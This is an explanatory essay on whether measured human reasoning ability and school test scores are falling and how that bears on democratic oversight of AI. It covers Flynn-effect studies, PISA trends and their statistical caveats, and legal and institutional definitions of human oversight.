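# Is human epistemic capacity declining, and what does it mean for democratic oversight of AI?

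## What is said to be declining, and what democratic oversight of AI asks of people

Epistemic capacity is the ability of a person or a public to find, understand, weigh and use evidence. For most of the twentieth century, the usual measures of it, such as years of schooling and average IQ scores, rose in rich countries. Some of those measures have since begun to fall, and journalists, education officials and policy analysts now ask whether people are getting worse at thinking. The question matters politically because governments face decisions about advanced AI, which a handful of companies develop and few voters understand in any detail. If publics are losing the ability to follow these decisions, they may also be losing the ability to control them. Both the decline and its effect on democratic control are open to dispute.

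### The claim

The strongest recent version of the claim of decline is John Burn-Murdoch's *Have humans passed peak brain power?* (Financial Times, March 2025). Burn-Murdoch, the newspaper's chief data reporter, argues that the average person's ability to reason and solve new problems seems to have peaked in the early 2010s and fallen since. He cites falling international test scores among teenagers and adults, a survey in which a growing share of American 18-year-olds report trouble concentrating or learning, and a drop in book reading. He suspects the cause is a change in how people take in information, from web pages that ended to feeds that refresh without limit and notifications that interrupt whatever they are doing. He grants that active, deliberate use of digital technology often does no harm and sometimes does good.

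Burn-Murdoch also concedes that nobody would argue the biology of the human brain has changed in so short a time, and he calls underlying intellectual capacity "surely undimmed". He writes that outcomes depend on "both potential and execution", and he thinks the digital environment is hurting execution.

The concession is in a little tension with the headline claim. If potential is intact and test scores are still falling, the scores must also depend on something else, perhaps skills that people no longer practise or the effort they make in the test room. Burn-Murdoch leans towards focus and application. But a pupil who never learned to read a graph can get the same score as one who was not paying attention, so the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. The argument about causes is weaker still, since it rests largely on timing. When the philosophy news site Daily Nous shared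 the article in *Are Human Reasoning Abilities Declining?*, its writer found the data worrying but could not judge whether the picture was complete. One commenter complained that people who agree about the decline tend to treat their favourite cause, usually the smartphone, as too obvious to need an argument.

In *Don't Tread on Me*, a 2026 policy memo from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, Ferial Saeed argues that AI wears down human cognition and democratic accountability at the same time. In Saeed's account, officials hand decisions to software that outsiders cannot inspect. The main example is COMPAS, a program that forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend and informs sentencing and parole in some American courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the program was opaque but still rejected a challenge to it. Members of the public, for their part,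 habitually hand mental tasks to chatbots, which dulls the skills they would need to question officials. Saeed warns that, as a result, "citizens may lose the ability to hold power accountable". Saeed also notes that research on generative AI is still young, that thoughtful use can sharpen thinking, and that similar fears about calculators proved unfounded.

Burn-Murdoch's and Saeed's arguments support each other less than they seem to. The decline Burn-Murdoch describes began about a decade before generative AI reached the mainstream in 2022, and he attributes it to feeds rather than chatbots. Saeed's evidence on cognition concerns people who rely on AI for particular tasks, and the memo cites no measurement of whether they contest official decisions less often. Some of the problems Saeed describes also have little to do with cognitive decline. According to research the memo cites, American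 voters do not punish anti-democratic conduct by politicians even when they oppose it. Over 70% of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, compared with 20% two decades ago. Either problem could weaken public control of AI even if test scores did not fall.

A milder version of the worry appears in official documents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published the latest results of its PISA tests of 15-year-olds in September 2026. In the foreword, its education director, Andreas Schleicher, warned that if schools fail to cultivate judgement, AI "could quietly erode some of the foundations of our civic life".

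### Four things that can fall separately

All three writers use words like reasoning, attention, skill and judgement interchangeably, so it helps to split epistemic capacity into four parts. Reasoning ability lets a person work out something new from the material at hand. Learned skill is what people acquire by practice, such as following a long text or handling percentages. Knowledge is what a person already remembers about the subject. The last part is the attention and effort the person actually applies.

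In an invented news report, a journalist describes an AI bill that would require companies that train very large models to report serious accidents to a regulator. In the ninth paragraph, the journalist mentions that a company opposing the bill has pointed out that recorded accidents in a neighbouring state rose by half, from eight to twelve, in the year after a similar law passed. In the last paragraph, the journalist adds that the bill now goes to committee.

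The neighbouring state's figures may not count against the law, because more accidents appear in the records once companies have to report them, whether or not more happen. A retired clerk of the legislature who reads fluently, knows the procedure by heart and finishes the article might still miss this explanation, though it would have been obvious to the clerk thirty years earlier. With age, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems tends to decline before vocabulary and general knowledge do.

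A sharp 19-year-old could grasp the same point at once if a friend explained it in conversation, but loses the thread of the article by the sixth paragraph. The 19-year-old reasons well but lacks skill at reading long texts, because school offered little practice with them. Another reader follows every sentence and spots the statistical trap, but lacks the political knowledge to act on the article. This reader has not followed politics since the local newspaper closed and takes "goes to committee" to mean that the matter is settled, when a letter to a representative may matter most at that stage.

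A lawyer who reads two paragraphs of the bill on a phone between messages will miss the flaw in the ninth. The same lawyer would find it in minutes if a client paid for an opinion.

All four could easily give the same answer to an opinion poll on the bill, though they would need quite different kinds of help. The parts also affect one another, so one can decline alone for some years, but probably not forever. People who stop making the effort to read long texts lose practice and eventually skill, and knowledge of a subject makes any text about it easier to read.

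Within days of the 2025 PISA results, some commentators were treating different parts of epistemic capacity as one. The columnist Rich Lowry, in *Are we getting dumber?* (2026), thought the falling scores looked like "the Flynn effect in reverse", the Flynn effect being the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. But PISA covers reading, mathematics and science, which pupils largely learn at school, while IQ tests rely much more on reasoning with unfamiliar material. Falling PISA scores therefore do not by themselves show that the Flynn effect has reversed. The education writer Carl Hendrick, discussing the same results in *The Great Reading Recession* (2026), denied that pupils had become "less cognitively capable" and blamed schools for teaching reading as a general technique while neglecting what pupils read about. He may be wrong about the schools, but his explanation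 is coherent, and if it is right, knowledge and skill have both fallen while reasoning ability has not.

### How to read a falling average

Psychologists distinguish maximal performance, which is what people can do when they are tested and try, from typical performance, which is what they do in daily life. The lawyer's maximal performance on the AI bill is excellent, but their typical performance is poor. An entrance examination comes close to measuring maximal performance, and a log of what someone reads on a phone measures typical performance. PISA falls somewhere in between because it is a test but, as Schleicher points out in the OECD foreword, pupils do not revise for it and the results do not affect their grades. He also reports that the share of "hasty readers", pupils who rush through a text and answer quickly and wrongly, almost doubled between 2018 and 2025. Some may be unable to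 read more carefully, and others may see no reason to.

The distinction between typical and maximal performance matters for politics because nobody tests voters, so their typical performance is usually what counts, whereas judges and regulators' staff have jobs that make them try. If only typical performance has fallen, people still have the ability, and a scandal or an accident might prompt them to use it, which would not be possible if maximal performance had fallen too.

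Researchers compare declines on different tests by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. One SD is 15 points on an IQ scale and about 100 points on the original PISA scale, so a drop of 1.5 IQ points and a drop of 10 PISA points are both about 0.1 SD. Converting scores to SD does not show whether the two tests measure the same ability.

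If scores follow a bell curve and the whole curve shifts down by 0.25 SD, the average person scores higher than 40% of people did before the shift, instead of 50%. That change would be hard to notice in conversation, but the proportional change is larger at the extremes. The share of people below the old cutoff for the bottom 16% grows to about 23%, and the share above a mark that 2.3% used to pass shrinks to about 1.2%. A country that recruits its specialists from the top of the curve would have roughly half as many candidates above the old mark. These figures hold only if the whole curve moves, and an average alone cannot show whether it did.

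An average can also fall because of a cohort effect or a period effect. In a cohort effect, new generations differ from older ones and keep that difference for life, so the population changes slowly as some people die and others grow up. In a period effect, something such as a pandemic or a new device changes people of all ages at about the same time. A test that only 15-year-olds sit cannot separate the two, because it measures each generation only once. Burn-Murdoch notes that adult scores have fallen in every age group, which fits a period effect better than a problem confined to the young.

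A decline in average scores could also reflect a composition effect, meaning a change in the mix of people who take the test. Imagine a country where teenagers who leave school early never sit the national test. Pupils who would stay in school regardless average 520 points. Pupils from the group that tends to leave early average 460 when they do stay, and at first they make up 20% of test-takers, so the national average is 508. Then a reform keeps more teenagers in school, and the second group grows to 40% of test-takers. The average falls by 12 points (0.12 SD) to 496, although neither group has got worse and the country is probably better educated than before. Even if both groups had improved by 3 points, the average would still have fallen, to 499.

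A composition effect can reflect a real change. When the mix of people in the electorate itself changes, the average voter changes too, even if nobody has lost any ability. But that change is not evidence that phones or chatbots are damaging anyone's mind.

### What democratic oversight means

Democratic oversight of AI is the public's power, through votes, representatives, regulators, courts and the press, to learn what AI developers do and make them change it. This power has to last beyond a single decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes letting people report problems with AI systems already in use, ties democratic legitimacy to citizens' ability to respond to what their government is doing now and to revoke their consent. On that view, consulting the public before a law passes is not enough.

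In AI law and engineering, "human oversight" usually means something much narrower. Under *Article 14*, the human-oversight clause of the EU's AI Act (European Commission edition), the overseer is a person in charge of one high-risk system while it runs. The provider must enable that person to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting its output too readily, override it and stop it. According to the annotated online edition of *Article 14*, the clause will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

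*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and spreads it over at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, a system designer watches for a slow loss of accuracy and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. All three may do their jobs perfectly without anyone asking the public whether the hospital should use the tool, or whether the company that made it should build a stronger one.

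Technical testing of models is also separate from democratic oversight. Evaluators test a model to find out what it can do and how it fails. Oversight depends on their findings, but a test result does not settle which risks are acceptable or who should bear them.

Military AI can be closely supervised without being subject to democratic oversight. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, argue that when algorithms take part in decisions about the use of force, oversight typically stays inside classified command structures without reaching legislatures or the public. One of their precedents is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. They write that no congressional committee received a briefing on its authorisation before its release. The officers in charge may have supervised it closely, but no elected body could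 object.

Gaube and colleagues say that an individual overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to act effectively. They warn that an overseer with responsibility but no power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control. A public overseeing AI also needs understanding and control, but its members can divide the understanding among themselves. Few citizens have to know how a model works if some regulators and journalists do, and if the rest can tell whom to believe and will pay attention when it matters.

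*Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, argues that AI issues are complex and require well-informed citizens. It cites a poll in which people preferred AI companies to do the regulating, although only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Those answers would give a legislator little guidance. But according to the subtitle, the problem is that policymakers "are not really listening", which better-informed citizens would not solve on their own.

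Researchers need to establish whether epistemic capacity is falling before they can work out how a decline would affect oversight, because the effects depend on what has fallen, by how much and in whom. If voters are making less effort, they might make more once the stakes become plain, but weaker reading skill in one generation would stay in the electorate for decades. If an average fell only because more people now take the test, no remedy would be needed. Someone who starts from weak AI regulation and looks for a cause can easily blame declining ability, even where secrecy or a shortage of public experts would explain it equally well. Even if the public's abilities have held steady, AI may still be too hard for people to oversee.

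## IQ scores: the long rise and the reported reversal

Rich Lowry calls falling school scores "the Flynn effect in reverse", a phrase that comes from research on IQ tests. Few other measures of ability go back as far as these tests. Norway's army, for example, has used the same questions since the 1950s. But researchers have never agreed on what a change in the average score means, even when scores were rising.

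### How researchers compute a trend between generations

An IQ score shows only how a person did compared with a reference group. Publishers give each new edition of a test to a sample that matches the population and set the scale so that this sample averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The published average therefore stays at 100 from one edition to the next, however much performance changes. To find a trend, researchers have to compare the reference groups with each other.

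The simplest way to compare successive cohorts is to give them the same test and count the right answers. Suppose 18-year-olds averaged 20 right answers out of 36 in 1960 and 22 in 1970, with an SD of 6. The later cohort did better by a third of an SD, or 5 IQ points. Armies that test their conscripts have collected such data for decades.

When a test has been revised, researchers can give both editions to the same group. If the group averages 100 on a test with a brand-new reference sample and 103 on one whose sample is ten years old, the gap should come from the samples, since the same people took both tests. An average person today would then have been 3 points above average ten years ago. Half the group takes the old test first and half the new one, because people tend to do better on their second attempt.

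James Flynn, a New Zealand researcher, compared the reference samples of successive American IQ tests and showed in 1984 that scores had been rising by about 3 points a decade since 1932. Scores also rose in many other countries. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population-Representative German Student Samples* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that puts the worldwide gain between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points. The gain was about 35 points in fluid intelligence (reasoning with new material) and about 25 in crystallised intelligence (vocabulary, general knowledge and other things people learn).

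A 30-point rise in IQ scores is hard to interpret as an equal rise in general intelligence. It would put the average person of 1909 at about 70 on the 2013 scale, near the threshold for a diagnosis of intellectual disability, and nobody believes that half the population was disabled. Flynn eventually argued, as Fuchs (2025) recounts in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, that modern schooling had taught people to put on "scientific spectacles". They had learned to sort things into abstract categories and reason about hypothetical cases, which IQ tests reward. On this account, the gains were real but narrower than a general rise in intelligence, and the same could be true of any losses.

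### Where scores have fallen

Researchers have reported falling IQ scores in Norway, Denmark, Finland, France, Britain, the United States and several other countries. Fuchs reviews these reports and judges that most have weak methods, cover only some abilities or reflect something particular to one country. One Dutch estimate used reaction times as a stand-in for IQ. The studies from Norway, the United States and Germany have much larger samples than most.

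Norway has the longest series of scores. Its armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954 (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025, *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*). In its three parts, conscripts complete patterns of figures (matrices), match words of similar meaning and solve arithmetic problems. The average score rose until 1993 and then fell.

In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 to look for the cause of the reversal. One theory held that less able parents were having more children and that better schools and health care had hidden the effect for a while. If so, average scores would fall across the population but not between brothers, since a younger son does not inherit worse genes than an older one. The researchers therefore compared the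 trend across families, measured from first-born sons, with the trend between brothers.

*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) compares the trend in scores across families with the trend between brothers. Across families, scores rose up to the men born in 1975 and then declined. A simple comparison of brothers showed the same turning point but a much smaller decline. The researchers then allowed for three complications in families whose first two children were boys. First, the brother of a very high scorer will usually score closer to the average, because part of a very high score is luck. Second, the gap between older and younger brothers can change over time. Third, in later years more men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw figures had understated the decline. After these corrections, the trend between brothers matched the trend across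 families.

This is strong evidence against a genetic explanation, and it also counts against the idea that the average fell only because different families were having sons. Something changed between one brother's youth and the next, but Bratsberg does not claim to know what. The comparison also cannot show that the younger brothers were worse at thinking. A question that had gone out of date in the meantime would have been harder for the younger brother too, and that would have appeared in the statistics as an effect of the environment.

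The largest American study, Dworak, Revelle and Condon's (2023) *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample*, covers 394,378 adults who answered some reasoning questions as part of a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The researchers compared people of the same age in different years, such as 18-year-olds in 2006 with 18-year-olds in 2018.

For people aged 18 to 60, the overall score fell by 0.013 SD a year, or about 2 IQ points a decade. Scores on matrix problems and on continuing a series of letters or numbers each fell by somewhat less than 2 points a decade. Verbal reasoning scores barely changed. Scores for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes, which the survey included only from 2011, rose by about 4.5 points a decade.

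Later participants had more education than earlier ones. When the researchers adjusted for education and gender, the overall decline steepened to about 3.5 points a decade, and the gain in rotation shrank to about 2 points. But the adjustment may overstate the decline. When more people go to college, the newcomers may score lower on average than earlier students but higher than the people who still do not go. Average scores can then fall in both groups even if nobody's ability has changed.

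The sample is also a weakness. People found the survey through search engines, social media and psychology websites. About two thirds of them were women, and more than a third were at college. Nothing ensured that participants in 2018 resembled those in 2006. Northwestern University's *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), the press release for the study, cautions that the results do not mean people's mental ability is lower.

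Oberleiter and colleagues avoided that problem in Germany by using PISA's representative samples of 15-year-olds. Across 2012, 2018 and 2022, 19,474 pupils were each given 14 minutes to solve 16 puzzles, which were sequences of geometric figures with two elements missing. Performance fell by the equivalent of 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade, faster than scores had risen in the twentieth century. This kind of reasoning had shown some of the largest gains during the long rise.

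German scores fell by 0.25 to 0.33 SD between 2012 and 2018, depending on the method, and by less than 0.1 SD between 2018 and 2022. Most of the decline came before the pandemic, which therefore cannot explain it. But the larger drop coincides with a change in the test, when pupils went from doing the puzzles on paper in 2012 to doing them on a computer in 2018 and 2022.

### Where scores have held up or risen

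The fifth edition of the best-known American IQ test for adults, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), came out in 2024. In *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) used studies from its manual in which the same people took the new test and an older one. In one, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took the WAIS-5 and the previous edition, whose reference sample dates from 2007 and 2008. In the other, 98 sixteen-year-olds took the WAIS-5 and the Wechsler test for children. Both comparisons still showed a gain, but of 1.2 points a decade, well below the usual 3.

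The samples are small. The adults' gap is just under 2 points over about fifteen years, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. That margin is a rough calculation from how closely the two tests agree, and it leaves out any error in the reference samples. For the teenagers the margin is about 1.5 points, so their gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only two dates, so the same result could appear if American scores had risen until 2012 and fallen since.

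The rate at which IQ scores rise matters in US death penalty cases. The Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities since 2002, and courts commonly lower a defendant's score by 0.3 points for every year since the test's reference sample was taken. If scores now rise by only 0.12 points a year, that correction is too large.

Averages may also hide opposite trends. Winter and colleagues describe a study in which more than 10,000 American adolescents took a matrix test. Scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 among those below 70. Scores also rose at age 13 and fell at age 18. Fuchs warns that the sample came from research on psychiatric disorders and may not represent adolescents in general.

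Fuchs's own results contradict the German school study. Four samples of German speakers, 1,223 people in all, took a version of Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns, in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024. Scores stayed flat for the first ten years and then rose. The gain averaged about 4 points a decade over the whole period and reached 11 over some intervals.

Both studies test reasoning with figures among German speakers, and they overlap for about a decade, but their results cannot both hold for the whole population. The German school study has sixteen times as many participants, but they were all about 15, and the American study of adolescents suggests that trends can differ by age. Fuchs's samples average about 300 people. A gain of 11 points a decade is also far above what is usual in rich countries, so a change in who took part seems likely to explain some of it. The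 school study is the better guide to German teenagers, but it leaves open what has happened to German adults.

Older people's scores on cognitive tests have risen. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) uses data from SHARE, a survey of Europeans aged 50 and over, covering 128,610 participants in 22 countries between 2005 and 2022. Interviewers asked people to name as many animals as they could in a minute, recall ten words immediately and again later, work out percentages, and count down from 100 in sevens. Scores for naming animals rose by the equivalent of 4 IQ points a decade and immediate recall by 3.2, but scores on the number tasks rose by only about 1.

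Much of this came from age and schooling. With both held constant, the yearly gain in animals named fell by about half, the gain in immediate recall fell by about two thirds, and the small gains in the number tasks turned into slight losses. SHARE-ERIC, the survey organisation, titled its own summary *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, but says further down that these generations are not "broadly smarter".

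Better-schooled older people still do better on the tasks, whatever the reason, and they vote. But the SHARE results are compatible with the Norwegian decline, because SHARE covers people from birth years over which scores were still rising. Someone who was 50 in 2022 was born in 1972, and Norwegian scores began to fall only among men born after 1975.

### Measurement invariance and item drift

A gap in scores between two generations reflects a difference in ability only if the test worked the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. When a single question becomes easier or harder for reasons other than ability, they call the change item drift.

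Imagine a vocabulary test with 20 questions, each asking for a synonym. In 1960, 60% of young people get each of 17 questions right. The other three are easier, and 80% get each of them right. By 2000 the words in those three questions, such as "hassock" (a footstool), have gone out of use, so only 30% get each of them right. On the other 17 questions, young people do exactly as well as their parents did.

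The average score on the vocabulary test fell from 12.6 correct answers to 11.1. With a standard deviation of 4, that is a drop of almost 6 IQ points, more than German pupils lost in ten years. But young people in 2000 may have known as many words as their parents, because the test leaves out newer words they knew, such as "download".

Researchers can detect this by comparing people from both years who did equally well on the other questions. If the people tested in 2000 still miss "hassock" far more often, the question has drifted. The usual model treats the expected score on each question as follows:

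expected score = easiness + loading × ability

The loading shows how strongly success on a question depends on ability. If each question's easiness and loading are the same in both years, only a change in ability can change the average. If they differ for a few questions, researchers can let those values vary between years and estimate the change in ability from the remaining questions. In the invented example, the estimated change would be zero.

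Drift can also raise scores. If shape puzzles become common in schoolbooks and games, children will find matrix questions easier without reasoning any better in daily life. So if drift explains the recent fall, it probably explains some of the earlier rise too.

### What fell in Norway and France

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists infer a general factor, usually written g, from this pattern. A test's loading on g is how strongly its scores are related to g. If a generation's general ability had fallen, its scores should fall on every test, and most on the tests with the highest loadings.

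Nordmo and colleagues fitted models to the Norwegian data in which the year of testing could change conscripts' general ability (g) and could also directly change their score on one part of the test. The rise up to 1993 came mostly from the matrices section. The fall since then came mostly from word comprehension and arithmetic, and in the models it was a decline in those specific abilities. The researchers conclude that neither the rise nor the fall tracks g, and they warn against using the scores to follow people over time without correcting for changes in the test.

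RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary of the study posted on a test company's forum, reports that matrix scores have been steady for the past generation and that arithmetic scores are lower now than in 1957. According to the summary, the researchers' explanation is that some words have become antiquated and schools now teach mathematical concepts instead of calculation by hand.

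But any estimate of g from only three kinds of task is rough. The conclusion also depends a good deal on matrix scores holding steady, and matrices are the task on which earlier generations gained most. If young Norwegians were still becoming more familiar with such puzzles, that could have hidden some loss in reasoning. Nordmo and colleagues give good reasons not to interpret the fall in Norwegian scores as a fall in general intelligence, but they do not prove that general intelligence stayed the same.

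In 2015, Dutton and Lynn reported that French scores on the Wechsler scale had fallen by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2009. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later reanalysis found some questions had worked differently for the two groups being compared, and that no decline remained after allowing for this. Fuchs reads the reanalysis as showing a small gain.

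### The limits of this explanation

Item drift is not enough to dismiss the German result. Oberleiter and colleagues tested for it by comparing a strict model, which holds the properties of every puzzle constant across the three years, with a looser one. The strict model fitted the data almost as well, with a drop in the fit index of 0.004, against a usual limit of 0.01. They therefore treat the decline as a real change in ability and reject the switch from paper to computer as an explanation.

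The rejection is a little too confident. The test for invariance checks whether some puzzles became harder relative to the others. If the computer made all of them harder in proportion to their loadings, or if pupils tried less hard throughout, the whole drop would appear in the model as a drop in ability. The test would be more likely to detect pupils giving up towards the end, because the last puzzles would then stand out. It therefore counts against some of the alternatives, but it cannot separate a general loss of reasoning from a general loss of effort, and PISA has no consequences for the pupils who take it.

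The Danish decline is also hard to explain by a few outdated words in the tests. Fuchs reports that Danish conscripts' scores fell by about 3 points a decade around the turn of the century, with declines on spatial tasks as well as verbal and numerical ones.

Losing a specific skill is still a loss. We can't tell whether a drop in scores matters from a model that finds it in one part of a test and not in g. Forgetting the word "hassock" does little harm, but a citizen who reads that accidents rose from eight to twelve needs to see at a glance that this is a 50% increase. A calculator can work that out, but only for someone who thinks to use one. Norway may have kept its reasoning ability and lost some learned skill, and voters need both.

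### Are abilities becoming less correlated?

Jakob Pietschnig's research group in Vienna has proposed another explanation for the confusing trends. People may be specialising, so being good at one mental task now predicts less about being good at another.

Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, use a decathlon to explain how specialisation could affect IQ scores. An athlete who starts training mainly for the javelin gains points overall at first. Later, javelin results improve more slowly while the neglected events get worse, and the total starts to fall. The athlete has become more specialised without becoming less athletic. Similarly, if each generation specialises more than the last, total IQ scores could rise, level off and then fall, and the result of any one test would depend on which abilities it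 included.

The evidence on whether performance on different cognitive tasks is becoming less closely related is mixed. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* compares 1,267 German speakers tested between 2005 and 2024. On the tasks that passed the check for invariance, scores all rose but became less closely related. In Andrzejewski and Oberleiter's study of 1,392 Austrians between 2005 and 2018, the share of the variation that a single factor could explain fell from 90.8% to 89.2%, a change small enough to be chance. Among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, most scores rose, with no sign that they had become less closely related. But this group was chosen for high ability, and the change might show up mainly among lower scorers. In the SHARE data, which cover far more people, the variation explained by a single factor rose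 slightly, from 84.1% to 85.0%.

Specialisation alone also does not explain falling scores. A correlation does not depend on the average, so abilities can become less correlated without any score going down, as they did in the sample of 1,267. Specialisation would lower figural reasoning scores only if people were neglecting that skill, and nobody has shown that German pupils were. Even so, a single IQ number may now describe a person, or a generation, less well than it used to.

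### Proposed causes of the reversal

Nutrition, medical care and schooling are the usual explanations for the long rise. Rogeberg told Science Norway that scores climbed as more young people completed upper secondary school and went to university. Once nearly everyone is well fed and well schooled, these causes can raise scores little further. That would explain a plateau, but scores would fall only if conditions got worse or some other cause lowered them.

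*The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, lists proposed explanations of the trend, including family size, exposure to technology, lead in the blood and changes in how people approach tests. Many of these factors are hard to separate because they changed in the same decades. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, one group of researchers concluded that immigration did not explain the fall in Norwegian scores. They pointed to people's reliance on digital tools to calculate and to the test's outdated vocabulary.

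Norwegian scores began falling in 1993, more than a decade before smartphones and social media feeds, so John Burn-Murdoch's explanation of endless feeds and notifications cannot account for the start of the decline there. It fits the American and German declines better, since the American study covers 2006 to 2018 and the German drop came between 2012 and 2018, but neither study measured how its participants used their phones. The declines may also have different causes, in which case the term "reverse Flynn effect" groups together separate phenomena.

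### What IQ trends can show about reasoning

IQ tests present short problems with one right answer and all the necessary information on the page. They measure how well people can find a rule in unfamiliar material when asked to, over a few minutes. They do not test whether people would notice that a source has an interest in the outcome, look for evidence against their own views, or read to the end of an article. A generation could therefore get better at these problems and worse at judging news reports, or the reverse.

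A change in the average score of teenagers or conscripts also takes a long time to affect the average of the electorate. Suppose, for simplicity, that scores rose by 3 points a decade up to the people born in 1975 and have fallen by 2 points a decade since, that each generation keeps its level for life, and that all generations are the same size. The average among voters aged 18 to 80 would begin to fall only around 2030, because until then new 18-year-olds would score higher than the 80-year-olds leaving the electorate, who were born long before the peak.

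If the cause acts on adults of every age at once, there is no such delay. Dworak and colleagues found lower overall scores at every age from 18 to 60 after adjusting for education and gender, which fits a change that affects everyone. But the fall was roughly twice as steep among 18- and 19-year-olds as among people in their thirties, as one would expect if newer generations were also reaching adulthood with lower scores.

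## School tests: reading, mathematics and science at age 15

School tests measure the skills a voter needs to understand a news report more directly than IQ tests do. These skills include following a long text and finding the evidence in a graph. Many countries repeat the tests every few years, so researchers can date a change in scores fairly precisely.

The largest of these tests is the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which began in 2000 and measures how well pupils apply what they know to everyday problems. In the 2025 round, average scores in reading and mathematics across OECD countries were the lowest on record. How strongly this supports a decline depends on how the OECD puts tests from different years on one scale.

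### How PISA compares one year with another

More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and regions took the 2025 test, representing about 33 million. Each country draws a sample of schools and then a sample of 15-year-olds within them. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann (2026), likened the method to an opinion poll. As with a poll, the results can be misleading if the people who take part are not representative. The OECD's *Student scores* advises caution with results from six places that missed a sampling standard: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States.

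No pupil answers every question. Each gets a selection, and statisticians combine the answers. Some questions stay secret and return in later rounds, and these shared questions tie the years together. In its simplest form, the model behind the scores looks like this:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty) / 80))

The 80 sets the width of the scale and is an illustrative figure. A pupil with an ability of 500 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 500 and a 73% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 420. Suppose pupils got 50% of the shared questions right in 2018 and 44% in 2025. If the questions are still as hard as they were in 2018, average ability must have fallen by about 19 points.

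The questions may have drifted, though. Perhaps half of them imply a fall of 14 points and the other half a fall of 24. The average is 19, but a test that had kept only the first half would have reported 14. Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from tying two tests together through a limited set of questions. It combines with the sampling errors of the two years:

error of the change = √(sampling error₁² + sampling error₂² + linking error²)

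With invented but realistic sampling errors of 2.5 points in each of the two test years and a linking error of 3 points, the combined error for one country is about 4.6 points, so a change of less than 9 points could be chance. Averaging 35 countries nearly eliminates the sampling errors, but the linking error remains because every country's trend depends on the same questions. A bad set of questions could therefore make scores appear to fall across all rich countries at once.

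Researchers disagree about how to measure this risk. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) describes a method in which statisticians rescale the old results and measure how far each country's average moves from the one first published. *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, by Robitzsch and Lüdtke, compares this method, which dates from 2015, with the earlier one. The official margins may be too narrow, because rescaling old results doesn't fully show how scores would have differed with other questions. A fall of 3 points in the OECD average means little, but only an implausibly bad set of questions could produce a fall of 28.

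### What fell, and when

The OECD reports these changes in average scores:

| | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2015 to 2025 | −28 | −22 | −7 |
| Other participants, 2015 to 2025 | −16 | −8 | broadly stable |
| OECD countries, 2022 to 2025 | −14 | −9 | no significant change |

Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by about 0.28 standard deviations in reading, 0.22 in mathematics and 0.07 in science. The average pupil in 2025 would have outscored only about 39% of 2015 pupils in reading. The reading drop equals about 4 points on an IQ scale, close to what German pupils lost per decade on figure puzzles, though the two tests measure different things.

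The OECD also converts points into schooling, at about 20 points a year. Researchers get this figure by comparing pupils who took the test at different ages and stages of schooling, for instance because a country moved its testing date. At that rate, the reading drop is nearly a year and a half of learning. But the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the yearly gain in reading at 25 points in Austria, 12 in the United States and 11 in Serbia, and warns against applying one figure everywhere. K-12 Dive, an American education news site, quotes the US education secretary, Linda McMahon, as equating the decline with seven months of learning. That fits a drop of 14 points at 20 points a year, but at the American rate the same drop would be more than a year of learning.

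Scores in the three subjects also began falling at different times. Science scores peaked in 2009 and have declined gradually since. Reading peaked at 501 in 2012, according to the Reuters report *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Internazionale, 2026), and has since dropped to 466. Mathematics stayed close to its 2003 level until 2018 and then fell sharply.

OECD officials stress that the decline began before the pandemic. This is true of reading, but most of the fall came after 2018. Reading scores fell about 10 points from 2012 to 2018 and about 25 from 2018 to 2025. Part of the earlier loss may be due to the test itself, because most countries moved from paper to computer in 2015. Jerrim, Micklewright and colleagues (2018) studied a trial in Germany, Ireland and Sweden and found that pupils randomly assigned to the computer version scored lower than those assigned to paper.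 The OECD adjusted for this, but Jerrim and colleagues doubted that the adjustment removed the whole effect.

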